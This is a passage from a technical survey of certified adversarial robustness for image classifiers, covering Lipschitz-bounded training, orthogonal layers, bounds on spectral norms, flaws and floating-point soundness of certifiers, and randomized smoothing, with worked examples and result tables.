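Tsuzuku and colleagues then trained a 16-layer residual network on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, with c = 0.01. They compared their training method with weight decay and with two methods that regularise the weight matrices: Parseval networks, which push the matrices towards orthogonality, and spectral norm regularisation, which penalises large spectral norms. The table gives the accuracy on clean images and under Carlini–Wagner attacks of three sizes.

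| Attack size | Lipschitz-margin training | Weight decay | Parseval network | Spectral norm regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 96.4% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| 0.2 | 86.9% | 72.4% | 71.4% | 73.7% |
| 0.5 | 55.1% | 21.0% | 17.9% | 20.4% |
| 1.0 | 17.7% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Lipschitz-margin training lowered clean accuracy by about two points and more than doubled accuracy under the attack of size 0.5. The other two regularisers had almost no effect, probably because the network's batch normalisation can scale a channel back up after the regulariser has shrunk its weights. Lipschitz-margin training bounds each convolution together with its batch normalisation, so the bound includes any increase in slope from this rescaling.

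The median certified radius was 0.029, enough to cover a change of one 8-bit step in about 55 of the 3,072 pixel values. More than half the images withstood an attack 17 times that size. A stronger attack would narrow the gap, since this one ran for 100 iterations without random restarts. But much of the gap probably comes from the bound, which gets looser with every layer.

In a further experiment they replaced some convolutions with average pooling followed by a convolution and raised c to 0.1. The median certified radius rose above 0.08, but clean accuracy fell to 86%.

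### An extra logit for inputs without a certificate

GloRo, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson proposed in 2021, uses the same inequality but leaves the original logits unchanged. As Brau and colleagues describe it, the method adds one logit for an extra class, written ⊥, that means "not certified":

f_⊥(x) = (second-largest logit) + √2 L ε,

where ε is the required radius. Training applies the ordinary cross-entropy loss to all the logits, including the extra one. The network predicts ⊥ exactly when the logit gap is too small to guarantee the radius ε.

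For the cat, dog and fox classifier, the extra logit is 6.94 at ε = 0.1, so the prediction is still cat. At ε = 0.2 the extra logit is 7.89, so the classifier abstains. The user can therefore tell from the prediction whether the guarantee holds.

EMMA, a later loss for the same purpose, adds a separate amount to each class's score for each input. According to Brau and colleagues, this enforces the large radius against the class that is actually close, while Lipschitz-margin training adds the same amount to the score of every incorrect class.

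### Training on local bounds

All these losses can use a local bound instead of the global one, since the bound only has to hold within the required radius. Yujia Huang and colleagues took this approach in *Training certifiably robust neural networks with efficient local Lipschitz bounds* (2021).

The small network shows why a local bound could help. Suppose the required radius at x = 0 is 0.5. With the product of the layer norms, 3.50, the gap would have to be at least 1.75, but it is only 1, so the loss would keep penalizing this input. Within 0.5 of the input, the third unit stays off and the bound drops to 0.4, so a gap of 0.2 is enough. A loss that uses the local bound can therefore stop penalizing this input, and training can concentrate on others.

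A local bound takes a lot of computation because it must be calculated separately for each input, during training and again for each certificate.

### Layers that cannot stretch a difference

Lipschitz-margin training lets L vary and measures it at each step. Most recent work fixes L at 1 by building the network from layers that each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The certified radius is then the logit gap divided by √2.

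The usual building block is a linear layer with an orthogonal weight matrix W, one for which WᵀW is the identity matrix I. Luo and colleagues give the short proof that such a layer preserves distances:

‖Wx − Wy‖² = (x − y)ᵀWᵀW(x − y) = ‖x − y‖².

Orthogonal layers also remove the misalignment that makes the product of layer norms too large, because an orthogonal matrix stretches every direction by a factor of 1.

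Tsuzuku and colleagues argued against forcing all singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions) towards 1, because a network needs to discard irrelevant features and keeping them may cause adversarial examples. Later results do not support this concern for networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) note in *LipNeXt* that even layers free to shrink some directions become nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

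The difficulty is keeping a matrix orthogonal while training changes it. A penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖², as in Parseval networks, keeps it only approximately orthogonal. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step of suitable size on this penalty changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999 over four steps. In practice there is time for only a few such steps after each update, and the classification loss then moves the matrix away from orthogonality again.

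### Two ways to build an orthogonal matrix

Instead of penalising the weights, one can let training adjust an unrestricted matrix θ and compute W from it with a formula that always gives an orthogonal result. The Cayley transform is a standard example. Let A = θ − θᵀ, which changes sign when transposed, and set

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Since Aᵀ = −A, the transpose of I − A is I + A. These two matrices commute, so every factor in WᵀW cancels with an inverse, leaving I. If θ is a 2 × 2 matrix whose only non-zero entry is a 1 in the top right corner, W rotates every vector by 90 degrees. Other values of that entry give other rotations, but none gives exactly 180 degrees. Luo and colleagues explain that the transform cannot produce an orthogonal matrix with eigenvalue −1, meaning one that reverses some direction.

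Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing*, use a different formula. Take an unrestricted matrix V with fewer columns than rows and linearly independent columns, and set

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The matrix P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects onto the space spanned by the columns of V, so P² = P. W = I − 2P is symmetric, and WᵀW = W² = I − 4P + 4P² = I. W reverses every vector in that space and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged. With the single column V = (3, 4), for example, W has rows (0.28, −0.96) and (−0.96, −0.28). It sends (3, 4) to (−3, −4) and leaves (4, −3) unchanged.

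One such layer can only reflect, so it cannot produce a 90-degree rotation, although two in a row can. It uses little memory, however. When Lai and colleagues tried different layers in the same architecture, they could fit twelve copies of their own layer in memory, and the same number for several others, but only six of the Cayley layer and two of LOT, another orthogonal layer.

### Convolutions, residual layers and shifts

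These formulas apply to a convolution after a Fourier transform. If the image wraps around at its edges, the transform turns a convolution into a separate matrix multiplication across channels for each spatial frequency. Making each of these matrices orthogonal makes the convolution orthogonal. Brau and colleagues note that the network then needs a Fourier transform and its inverse in every such layer, even after training.

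A layer can also have constant 1 without being linear. The convex potential layer (CPL) is

x − (2/‖θ‖²) θᵀ max(0, θx + b),

where ‖θ‖ is the spectral norm. Its slope matrix is I − (2/‖θ‖²) θᵀDθ, where D is diagonal with a 1 for each active ReLU and a 0 for each inactive one. The eigenvalues of θᵀDθ lie between 0 and ‖θ‖², so those of the slope matrix lie between −1 and 1. The layer therefore never lengthens a difference.

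Hu and colleagues avoid both the formula and the Fourier transform in their 2026 network, LipNeXt. Its weight matrices start orthogonal, and each training update multiplies them by the exponential of a small matrix A with Aᵀ = −A. This exponential is also orthogonal, so the weight matrices stay orthogonal. Because A is small, two to four terms after the I in the exponential's power series usually suffice. Rounding and truncation errors build up, so Hu and colleagues replace each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the data.

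This works for square matrices but not for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels one position along the image. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution within a single channel preserves norms only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The theorem applies only to kernels that are small compared with the image. On a 4 × 4 image, for instance, a 4 × 4 kernel with first row (½, ½, ½, −½) and zeros elsewhere also preserves norms.

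### Activations that preserve norms

A ReLU shrinks the difference between two inputs whenever at least one of them is negative. If the network's other layers cannot stretch differences, they cannot undo this shrinkage, so the logit gaps end up smaller than they could be.

Most 1-Lipschitz networks therefore use MaxMin, the GroupSort activation with groups of two, which puts the larger number in each pair first. At any given input this only reorders the numbers, so it preserves the norm of the gradient.

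LipNeXt takes the absolute value of a chosen share of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Hu and colleagues show that MaxMin is a special case, up to an orthogonal matrix before and after. The rotation sends (a, b) to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2). Taking the absolute value of the first number and rotating back gives

((a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2, (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2),

which is the maximum and the minimum. For (1, 3) the result is (3, 1).

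### Losses with an offset and a temperature

A 1-Lipschitz network can still give useless certificates if its logit gaps are small. Brau and colleagues describe a hinge loss, max(0, √2 ε − gap), which is zero as soon as the input has a certified radius of ε. A smoother and more common choice, due to Prach and Lampert, is

t × cross-entropy of the softmax of (f(x) − m e_y)/t,

where e_y is 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The offset m handicaps the true class, as the addition in Lipschitz-margin training does, and is typically √2 ε. The temperature t controls how strongly the loss concentrates on inputs that have not reached the target.

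With two classes and ε = 36/255, m is about 0.2. One input has a gap of 0.5 and already meets the target, and another has a gap of 0.1 and doesn't. The table shows how fast the loss falls as each gap grows.

| Temperature | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| t = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.73 |

At temperature t = 1, training pushes both inputs almost equally hard. At t = 0.1, it mostly pushes the input that falls short, and as t approaches 0, the loss becomes the hinge loss. This fits Brau and colleagues' observation that a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but reduces clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the network classifies correctly.

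Another loss, certificate regularisation, subtracts a multiple of the logit gap from the cross-entropy for every correctly classified input, however large the gap already is. Lai and colleagues object that a 1-Lipschitz network cannot enlarge all its gaps at once. Their logit annealing loss multiplies the offset cross-entropy above by (1 − p)^β, where p is the softmax probability of the true class after the offset and β is a positive setting. This factor shrinks towards 0 as the gap grows.

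They back the objection with a bound on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels, but the bound is too loose to prove the point. For a 1-Lipschitz network, it is the average 2-norm of the training inputs divided by τ, the gap at which their margin loss reaches zero. A CIFAR image of average brightness 0.5 has a norm of at least 27, so for any realistic τ the bound is far above 1/2, the largest possible complexity for a loss between 0 and 1.

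In experiments on CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation and 0.284 with logit annealing. On ImageNet, switching to logit annealing raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. Adding norm-preserving pooling then raised it to 37.1%, and adding the reflector layers raised it to 37.6%.

### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

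Most papers report certified accuracy at 2-norm radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. The smallest radius is equivalent to changing each of 1,296 pixel values by one 8-bit step. The table compares BRONet, from Lai and colleagues, with LipNeXt. Some versions were also trained on extra images generated by a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
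|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | No | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
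| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

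Accuracy under attack is at least the certified accuracy, because no attack can succeed within a certified radius, and at most the clean accuracy. For the largest CIFAR-10 LipNeXt, it is therefore between 81.7% and 92.7% at radius 36/255, and between 55.8% and 92.7% at 108/255. The guarantee does not determine whether an attack can succeed on 11.0% of images at the smaller radius and 36.9% at the larger one.

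LipNeXt's lead on ImageNet depends on which network it is compared with. At radius 36/255, Hu and colleagues report a gain of about three points over BRONet trained without generated images. BRONet trained with generated images is only half a point behind LipNeXt and has less than a twentieth of the parameters. The gain is clearer at radius 1, where LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of images and the earlier network LiResNet certifies 14.2%.

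The largest LipNeXt's CIFAR-100 results also look unusual. It loses 8 points between clean accuracy and a radius of 36/255, then 16 points over the next step of the same size, while BRONet loses 12 and then 11. An independent replication would be useful before anyone relies on the 55.2%.

The type of layer matters less than these comparisons may suggest. Lai and colleagues trained seven kinds of layer on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture, loss and generated images, and certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. Adding generated images to LiResNet's training had raised its certified accuracy at that radius from 69.8% to 78.1%.

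### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

The two ImageNet versions of LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters differ mainly in the radius they were trained for. The version trained for a radius of 36/255 classifies 57.0% of clean images correctly, and the version trained for a radius of 1 classifies 41.0%. This 16-point drop in clean accuracy is large for a guarantee at radius 1 that holds for about a fifth of the images.

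Networks of similar overall quality can also differ in how they balance clean accuracy against certified accuracy at large radii. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10 without generated images, Prach and Lampert's 2022 almost-orthogonal network still has the highest certified accuracy at radius 108/255 (49.0%), but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

Part of the lost accuracy seems to come from a shortage of data. Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, in which robustness on the training images stops carrying over to new ones. With generated images, the larger model reached 88.2% clean and 54.9% certified accuracy. More data therefore improved both, which a pure trade-off would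 not allow. The gain per added image shrinks, however, as each doubling of the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, according to a measurement by Prach and Lampert that Brau and colleagues cite.

The distances between classes would allow guaranteed radii of about 2.3 for 95% of CIFAR-10 training images, but the best network in the table certifies little more than half of the test images at a radius of 0.42. The current limit probably comes from the difficulty of training a network that reaches such large radii and generalises to new images.

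A 2-norm guarantee also implies an ∞-norm guarantee, and for a CIFAR-10 image a certified 2-norm radius of 108/255 covers an ∞-norm radius of 1.95/255. LipNeXt therefore has a certified accuracy of at least 55.8% at that ∞-norm distance, using one forward pass per image. Direct ∞-norm verification still certifies more. The CIFAR-10 network from this year's verification contest reaches 66.0% certified accuracy at 2/255, but its clean accuracy (83.5%) is lower than LipNeXt's, and its verifier may run for 1,000 seconds on one query.

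### What adversarial training reaches without a guarantee

Brau and colleagues point out that adversarial training searches only approximately for the most damaging perturbation of each input, so it minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Training on a Lipschitz bound minimises an upper bound instead. Adversarial training therefore restricts the network less but doesn't guarantee its robustness.

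Brau and colleagues report that the best attack-tested accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 74%, from a network trained on 300 million generated images with more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The researchers who trained it estimate that accuracy would level off at about 90%, and that reaching this level would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many.

Brau and colleagues do not state the norm or radius for the 74%. The usual CIFAR-10 benchmark allows ∞-norm changes of up to 8/255. If the figure refers to that benchmark, a Lipschitz certificate would need a 2-norm radius of about 1.74 to cover the same perturbations, which is four times the largest radius in the table. No network in the table has useful accuracy at a radius close to that. However, the 74% is only an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower it.

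## Guarantees weakened by power iteration, rounding and random sampling

A certified radius becomes only an estimate if the software that computes it may understate the Lipschitz constant or overstate the logit gap.

### Power iteration approaches the norm from below

Computing the layer product requires the spectral norm of each weight matrix M. Power iteration, the usual way to compute this norm, starts from a random vector u and repeatedly replaces u with MᵀMu. After each step, it estimates the norm as ‖Mu‖/‖u‖, the factor by which M lengthens u. The spectral norm is the largest such factor, so the estimate is never too large and is usually too small.

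A linear classifier with logits 3x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ + 3x₂ has a weight matrix that stretches (1, 1) by a factor of 2 and (1, −1) by a factor of 4, so its spectral norm is 4. At x = (1, 0) the logit gap is also 4, and the whole-network form of the certificate gives a radius of 4/(√2 × 4), or 0.707. This equals the distance from x to the decision boundary, the line x₁ = x₂. The table shows power iteration from the starting vector (1, 0.9).

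| Steps | Vector u | Estimated norm | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.9) | 2.008 | 1.41 |
| 1 | (4.6, 3) | 2.124 | 1.33 |
| 2 | (28, 2.4) | 2.997 | 0.94 |
| 3 | (265.6, −144) | 3.877 | 0.730 |
| 4 | (3520, −3033.6) | 3.992 | 0.709 |

Every radius in the table is too large. The first step raises the estimate by only 6%, so a program that stops when the change falls below 10% would report a radius almost twice the true one. If power iteration started from the vector (1, 1), the estimate would stay at 2, because MᵀM only rescales that vector.

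During training, Tsuzuku and colleagues run one step of power iteration per weight update and keep the vector u for the next update, which works if the weights change slowly. They found that u can get stuck in batch normalisation layers. Suppose such a layer multiplies two channels by 2 and 1, so that u settles on (1, 0). If training later changes the second factor to 5, u stays at (1, 0) and the estimate stays at 2 instead of rising to 5. They therefore add a small perturbation to u at every step.

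### A correction that holds with a known probability

For certification, Tsuzuku and colleagues give a theorem that turns the estimate into a probable upper bound. Rescale u to length 1 before each step, and let R_k be its length after step k, which approaches the squared spectral norm. Let n be the number of inputs to the layer and Δ = (R_k − R_{k−1})n. Then the squared norm exceeds R_k by less than

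(Δ + √(Δ(4R_k + Δ))) / 2

with a probability above 1 − √(2/π), or about 0.2, over the random starting vector.

With the unlucky start (1, 0.9), the corrected norm after two steps is 3.09, still below 4, and the radius is 0.91. After three steps, the corrected norm is 5.36, which is safe but loose.

A success rate of 0.2 is too low for a certificate, but repetition raises it quickly. If one runs 128 independent starts and keeps the largest corrected value, the result is too small only if every start fails, which has a probability below (2/π)⁶⁴, or about 3 in 10 trillion, for each layer. The bound relies only on the randomness of the starts, so it holds for any weight matrix.

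The factor n makes the correction hard to keep small for wide layers. With 3,072 inputs, keeping it to 1% of the squared norm requires successive values of R_k to agree to about 3 parts in 100 million, finer than 32-bit arithmetic can resolve. Tsuzuku and colleagues mention singular value decomposition as another accurate option. Their median certified radius of 1.02 on MNIST is a guarantee only with such a safeguard.

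### Gram iteration approaches the norm from above

In *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) avoid the problem by iterating on the matrix itself. They replace M with MᵀM and repeat this on the result, squaring the singular values at each step. After t steps, the bound is the Frobenius norm of the current matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), raised to the power 1/2ᵗ.

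The Frobenius norm is also the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never below the largest one. Repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the sum, which tightens the bound. For the matrix above, with singular values 4 and 2, the bounds after zero, one, two and three steps are 4.472, 4.061, 4.002 and 4.000004. The corresponding radii rise from 0.632 towards 0.707 but never exceed it, so the certificate is valid after any number of steps.

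In an experiment by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration reached the limit of numerical precision in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. Each Gram step takes more computation because it multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector. For convolutions, Gram iteration bounds the matrix at each spatial frequency separately and keeps the largest bound. As with the orthogonal convolutions, this assumes the image wraps around at its edges, but most convolutional layers pad it with a constant.

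### Three flaws in a published certifier

A sound formula can give false certificates if its code is wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes three ways to make the published code for GloRo, the method with an extra "not certified" logit, certify inputs that are not robust.

The first flaw is in the power iteration, where the code adds 10⁻⁹ to the length of u before rescaling it, to avoid dividing by zero. If a layer's weights are small enough that u is much shorter than 10⁻⁹, each rescaling shrinks u and the computed norm comes out too small. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. This has almost no effect on the labels or the true Lipschitz constants, but the code computed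 a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. Attacks found label changes within that distance for 8,682 of the certified test images.

The second flaw is that, when the code compares the predicted class with its rivals, it leaves out every class tied for the top score instead of only the predicted class. An input whose logits are all equal therefore has no rivals left and is certified for any radius, although its true radius is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent, and Tobler and colleagues did so for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks.

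The third flaw comes from rounding. When the weights are near 10⁻³⁸, the smallest size that 32-bit floating-point numbers represent at full precision, the code computes a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certifies every input at every radius.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks code against a written specification. The specification requires that whenever the program certifies an output at radius ε, every input within ε of the original receives the same label. The proof assumes some standard mathematics, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two facts behind Gram iteration.

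The program uses the last-layer form of the certificate and computes with exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. It finds upper bounds on the spectral norms by Gram iteration, truncating the entries to 16 decimal places after each step and adding a bound on the resulting error. It also finds upper bounds on square roots by Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for √x with the average of r and x/r. This average is never below √x because r and x/r multiply to x.

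| Dataset | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time to compute the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

Once the constants are known, certifying an output takes about 8 milliseconds. The certified accuracies are at most 0.22 percentage points below those from GloRo's code on the same networks. The flaws therefore hardly matter for untampered networks, but they matter a great deal for networks from untrusted sources. The verified program covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

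### Rounding inside the network

The Dafny proof still treats the network as a function of real numbers, whereas a deployed network rounds after almost every operation. Suppose the small network adds 20 million to its output and then subtracts it again. This changes nothing in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit floating-point numbers near 20 million can represent only even integers, so the output is rounded to an even integer.

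At x = −0.01, the exact margin is 1.002. The sum 20,000,001.002 rounds to 20,000,002, so the computed margin is 2. At x = 0, the sum is 20,000,001, halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule rounds it to 20,000,000. The computed margin is then 0, so the label changes within a distance of 0.01, although dividing the exact margin at x = −0.01 by the exact Lipschitz constant of 2.2 certifies a radius of 0.455.

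Certificates from a global Lipschitz constant are usually loose, but the slack does not always absorb rounding errors. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested the three networks that Tobler and colleagues had certified. Murray used an attack to cross the label boundary, then bisected back towards the original image. Each network had certified inputs whose computed label changed within the certified distance, at distances between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶.

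Distances that small have little practical importance. When Murray searched for counterexamples among ordinary 8-bit images at the radii in the table above, he found none for the original networks. He then altered the networks as an attacker could, adding a bias of a few million (one million for MNIST) to every unit of the last hidden layer and a compensating bias to the output layer. The altered MNIST network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the exact-arithmetic certifier still certified 9,549 test images. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within the certified radius that the network labels differently. He refuted 204 certificates for the altered Fashion MNIST network and 370 for the altered CIFAR-10 network.

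A larger Lipschitz constant cannot repair this. Rounding makes the network's output jump, so the computed function has no finite Lipschitz constant, a point that Goodfellow had raised against CLEVER. Murray instead keeps the constant of the exact network and bounds the rounding error separately. His condition certifies radius ε if, for every rival class,

computed gap − Lε − E_centre − E_ball > 0.

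E_centre bounds how far rounding can move the margin at the input x, and E_ball bounds how far it can move the margin at any input within ε of x. Both are necessary because the proof goes from the computed margin at x to the exact margin at x, uses the Lipschitz constant to bound the exact margin at any other input in the ball, and then goes from that to the computed margin there. In the example with 20 million, rounding can move the margin by 1 at x and by 1 at the other input, so the condition becomes 2 − Lε − 2 > 0, which is false for every ε.

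For a real network, the method first checks that no number in the calculation can overflow. It then bounds the rounding error layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error entering it by at most slightly more than the layer's spectral norm, and adds new error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles.

The next table gives the share of test inputs certified, whether or not their labels are correct. For the last column, Murray also runs a 64-bit copy of the network on each input to measure part of the 32-bit rounding error instead of assuming the worst case.

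| Dataset | Radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding bounded | Rounding partly measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST, 62 characters | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| HIGGS, particle physics data | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss is large on CIFAR-10 because the images have a norm about 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. The rounding bound grows with the norm of the input, while the term Lε grows with the radius. The network's size does not explain the large loss, since the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only about one point.

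The corrected certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted, and it takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input for these networks. Murray also runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic with a bound on its rounding error, which cuts the computation of the CIFAR-10 constants from hours to about 20 seconds. The method certifies nothing when it uses 16-bit numbers.

Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the certifier is unverified Python code that he wrote with help from generative AI and checked against the Dafny program's results. The proof also assumes standard rounding, but some software replaces extremely small numbers with zero. Murray extends the theory to that case without a machine-checked proof. He describes his method as the first Lipschitz certificate that is both efficient and sound under floating-point execution, so the certified accuracies of larger networks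 such as LipNeXt presumably assume exact arithmetic.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also relies on random samples, but it gives a guarantee with a stated confidence level. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) turn any classifier into a smoothed one, which returns the class that the original classifier is most likely to choose after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every input feature.

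Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class and p_B that of the runner-up, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The smoothed classifier's label is then constant within a 2-norm distance of

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With two classes this simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). To prove that case, Cohen and colleagues show that the original classifier that would lose its majority fastest as the input moves by δ is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Its probability for the first class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below the certified radius. Since such a classifier can occur, no larger radius follows from the probabilities alone.

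The formula is again a logit gap divided by a Lipschitz constant. Later work that Cohen and colleagues cite shows that Φ⁻¹ of any class's smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. If these values serve as the logits, the gap between two of them has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/σ, and dividing the gap by 2/σ gives the radius above. These bounds depend only on the noise, so they hold for any original network.

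For the small network at x = 0 with σ = 0.5, noise leaves the label unchanged with probability 0.9655, and the radius is 0.5 × 1.818 = 0.909. This equals the true radius because the network's label changes at only one point, as a linear classifier's does in one dimension.

### Sampling a probability and sampling a maximum

For a neural network, nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the certificate uses a lower confidence bound from repeated noisy runs. If 9,655 of 10,000 runs on the small network return the original label, p_A is above about 0.959 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a certified radius of 0.87.

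CLEVER computes the gap and estimates the slope from samples, whereas smoothing has a known bound on the slope and estimates the gap from samples. The slope in CLEVER is a maximum, so a region that no sample reaches can raise it by any amount, as in the small network with 784 inputs. In smoothing, a region that the noise reaches with probability one in a trillion can change p_A by at most a trillionth. The confidence bound on p_A also requires no assumption about the network, whereas CLEVER's fit assumes that the gradient norms follow a particular distribution.

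The confidence level applies to each input separately, so with 10,000 test inputs and 99.9% confidence, up to ten certificates could be false on average. Greater confidence or a larger radius requires more runs. Even if every run returns the same class, 1,000 runs certify at most 2.46σ at 99.9% confidence, and 100,000 runs certify 3.81σ. Brau and colleagues consider this computation a serious obstacle to using the method, since a Lipschitz-bounded network needs only one run.

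The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, so the original network may still change its label after a tiny perturbation. A certified label can be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same procedure to measure the radius around an adversarial input within which the smoothed classifier keeps its wrong label.

In exchange, smoothing works with any network architecture. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1, with clean accuracies of 67% and 57%. Seven years later, LipNeXt certified 22.4% at radius 1, but its bound involves no sampling.
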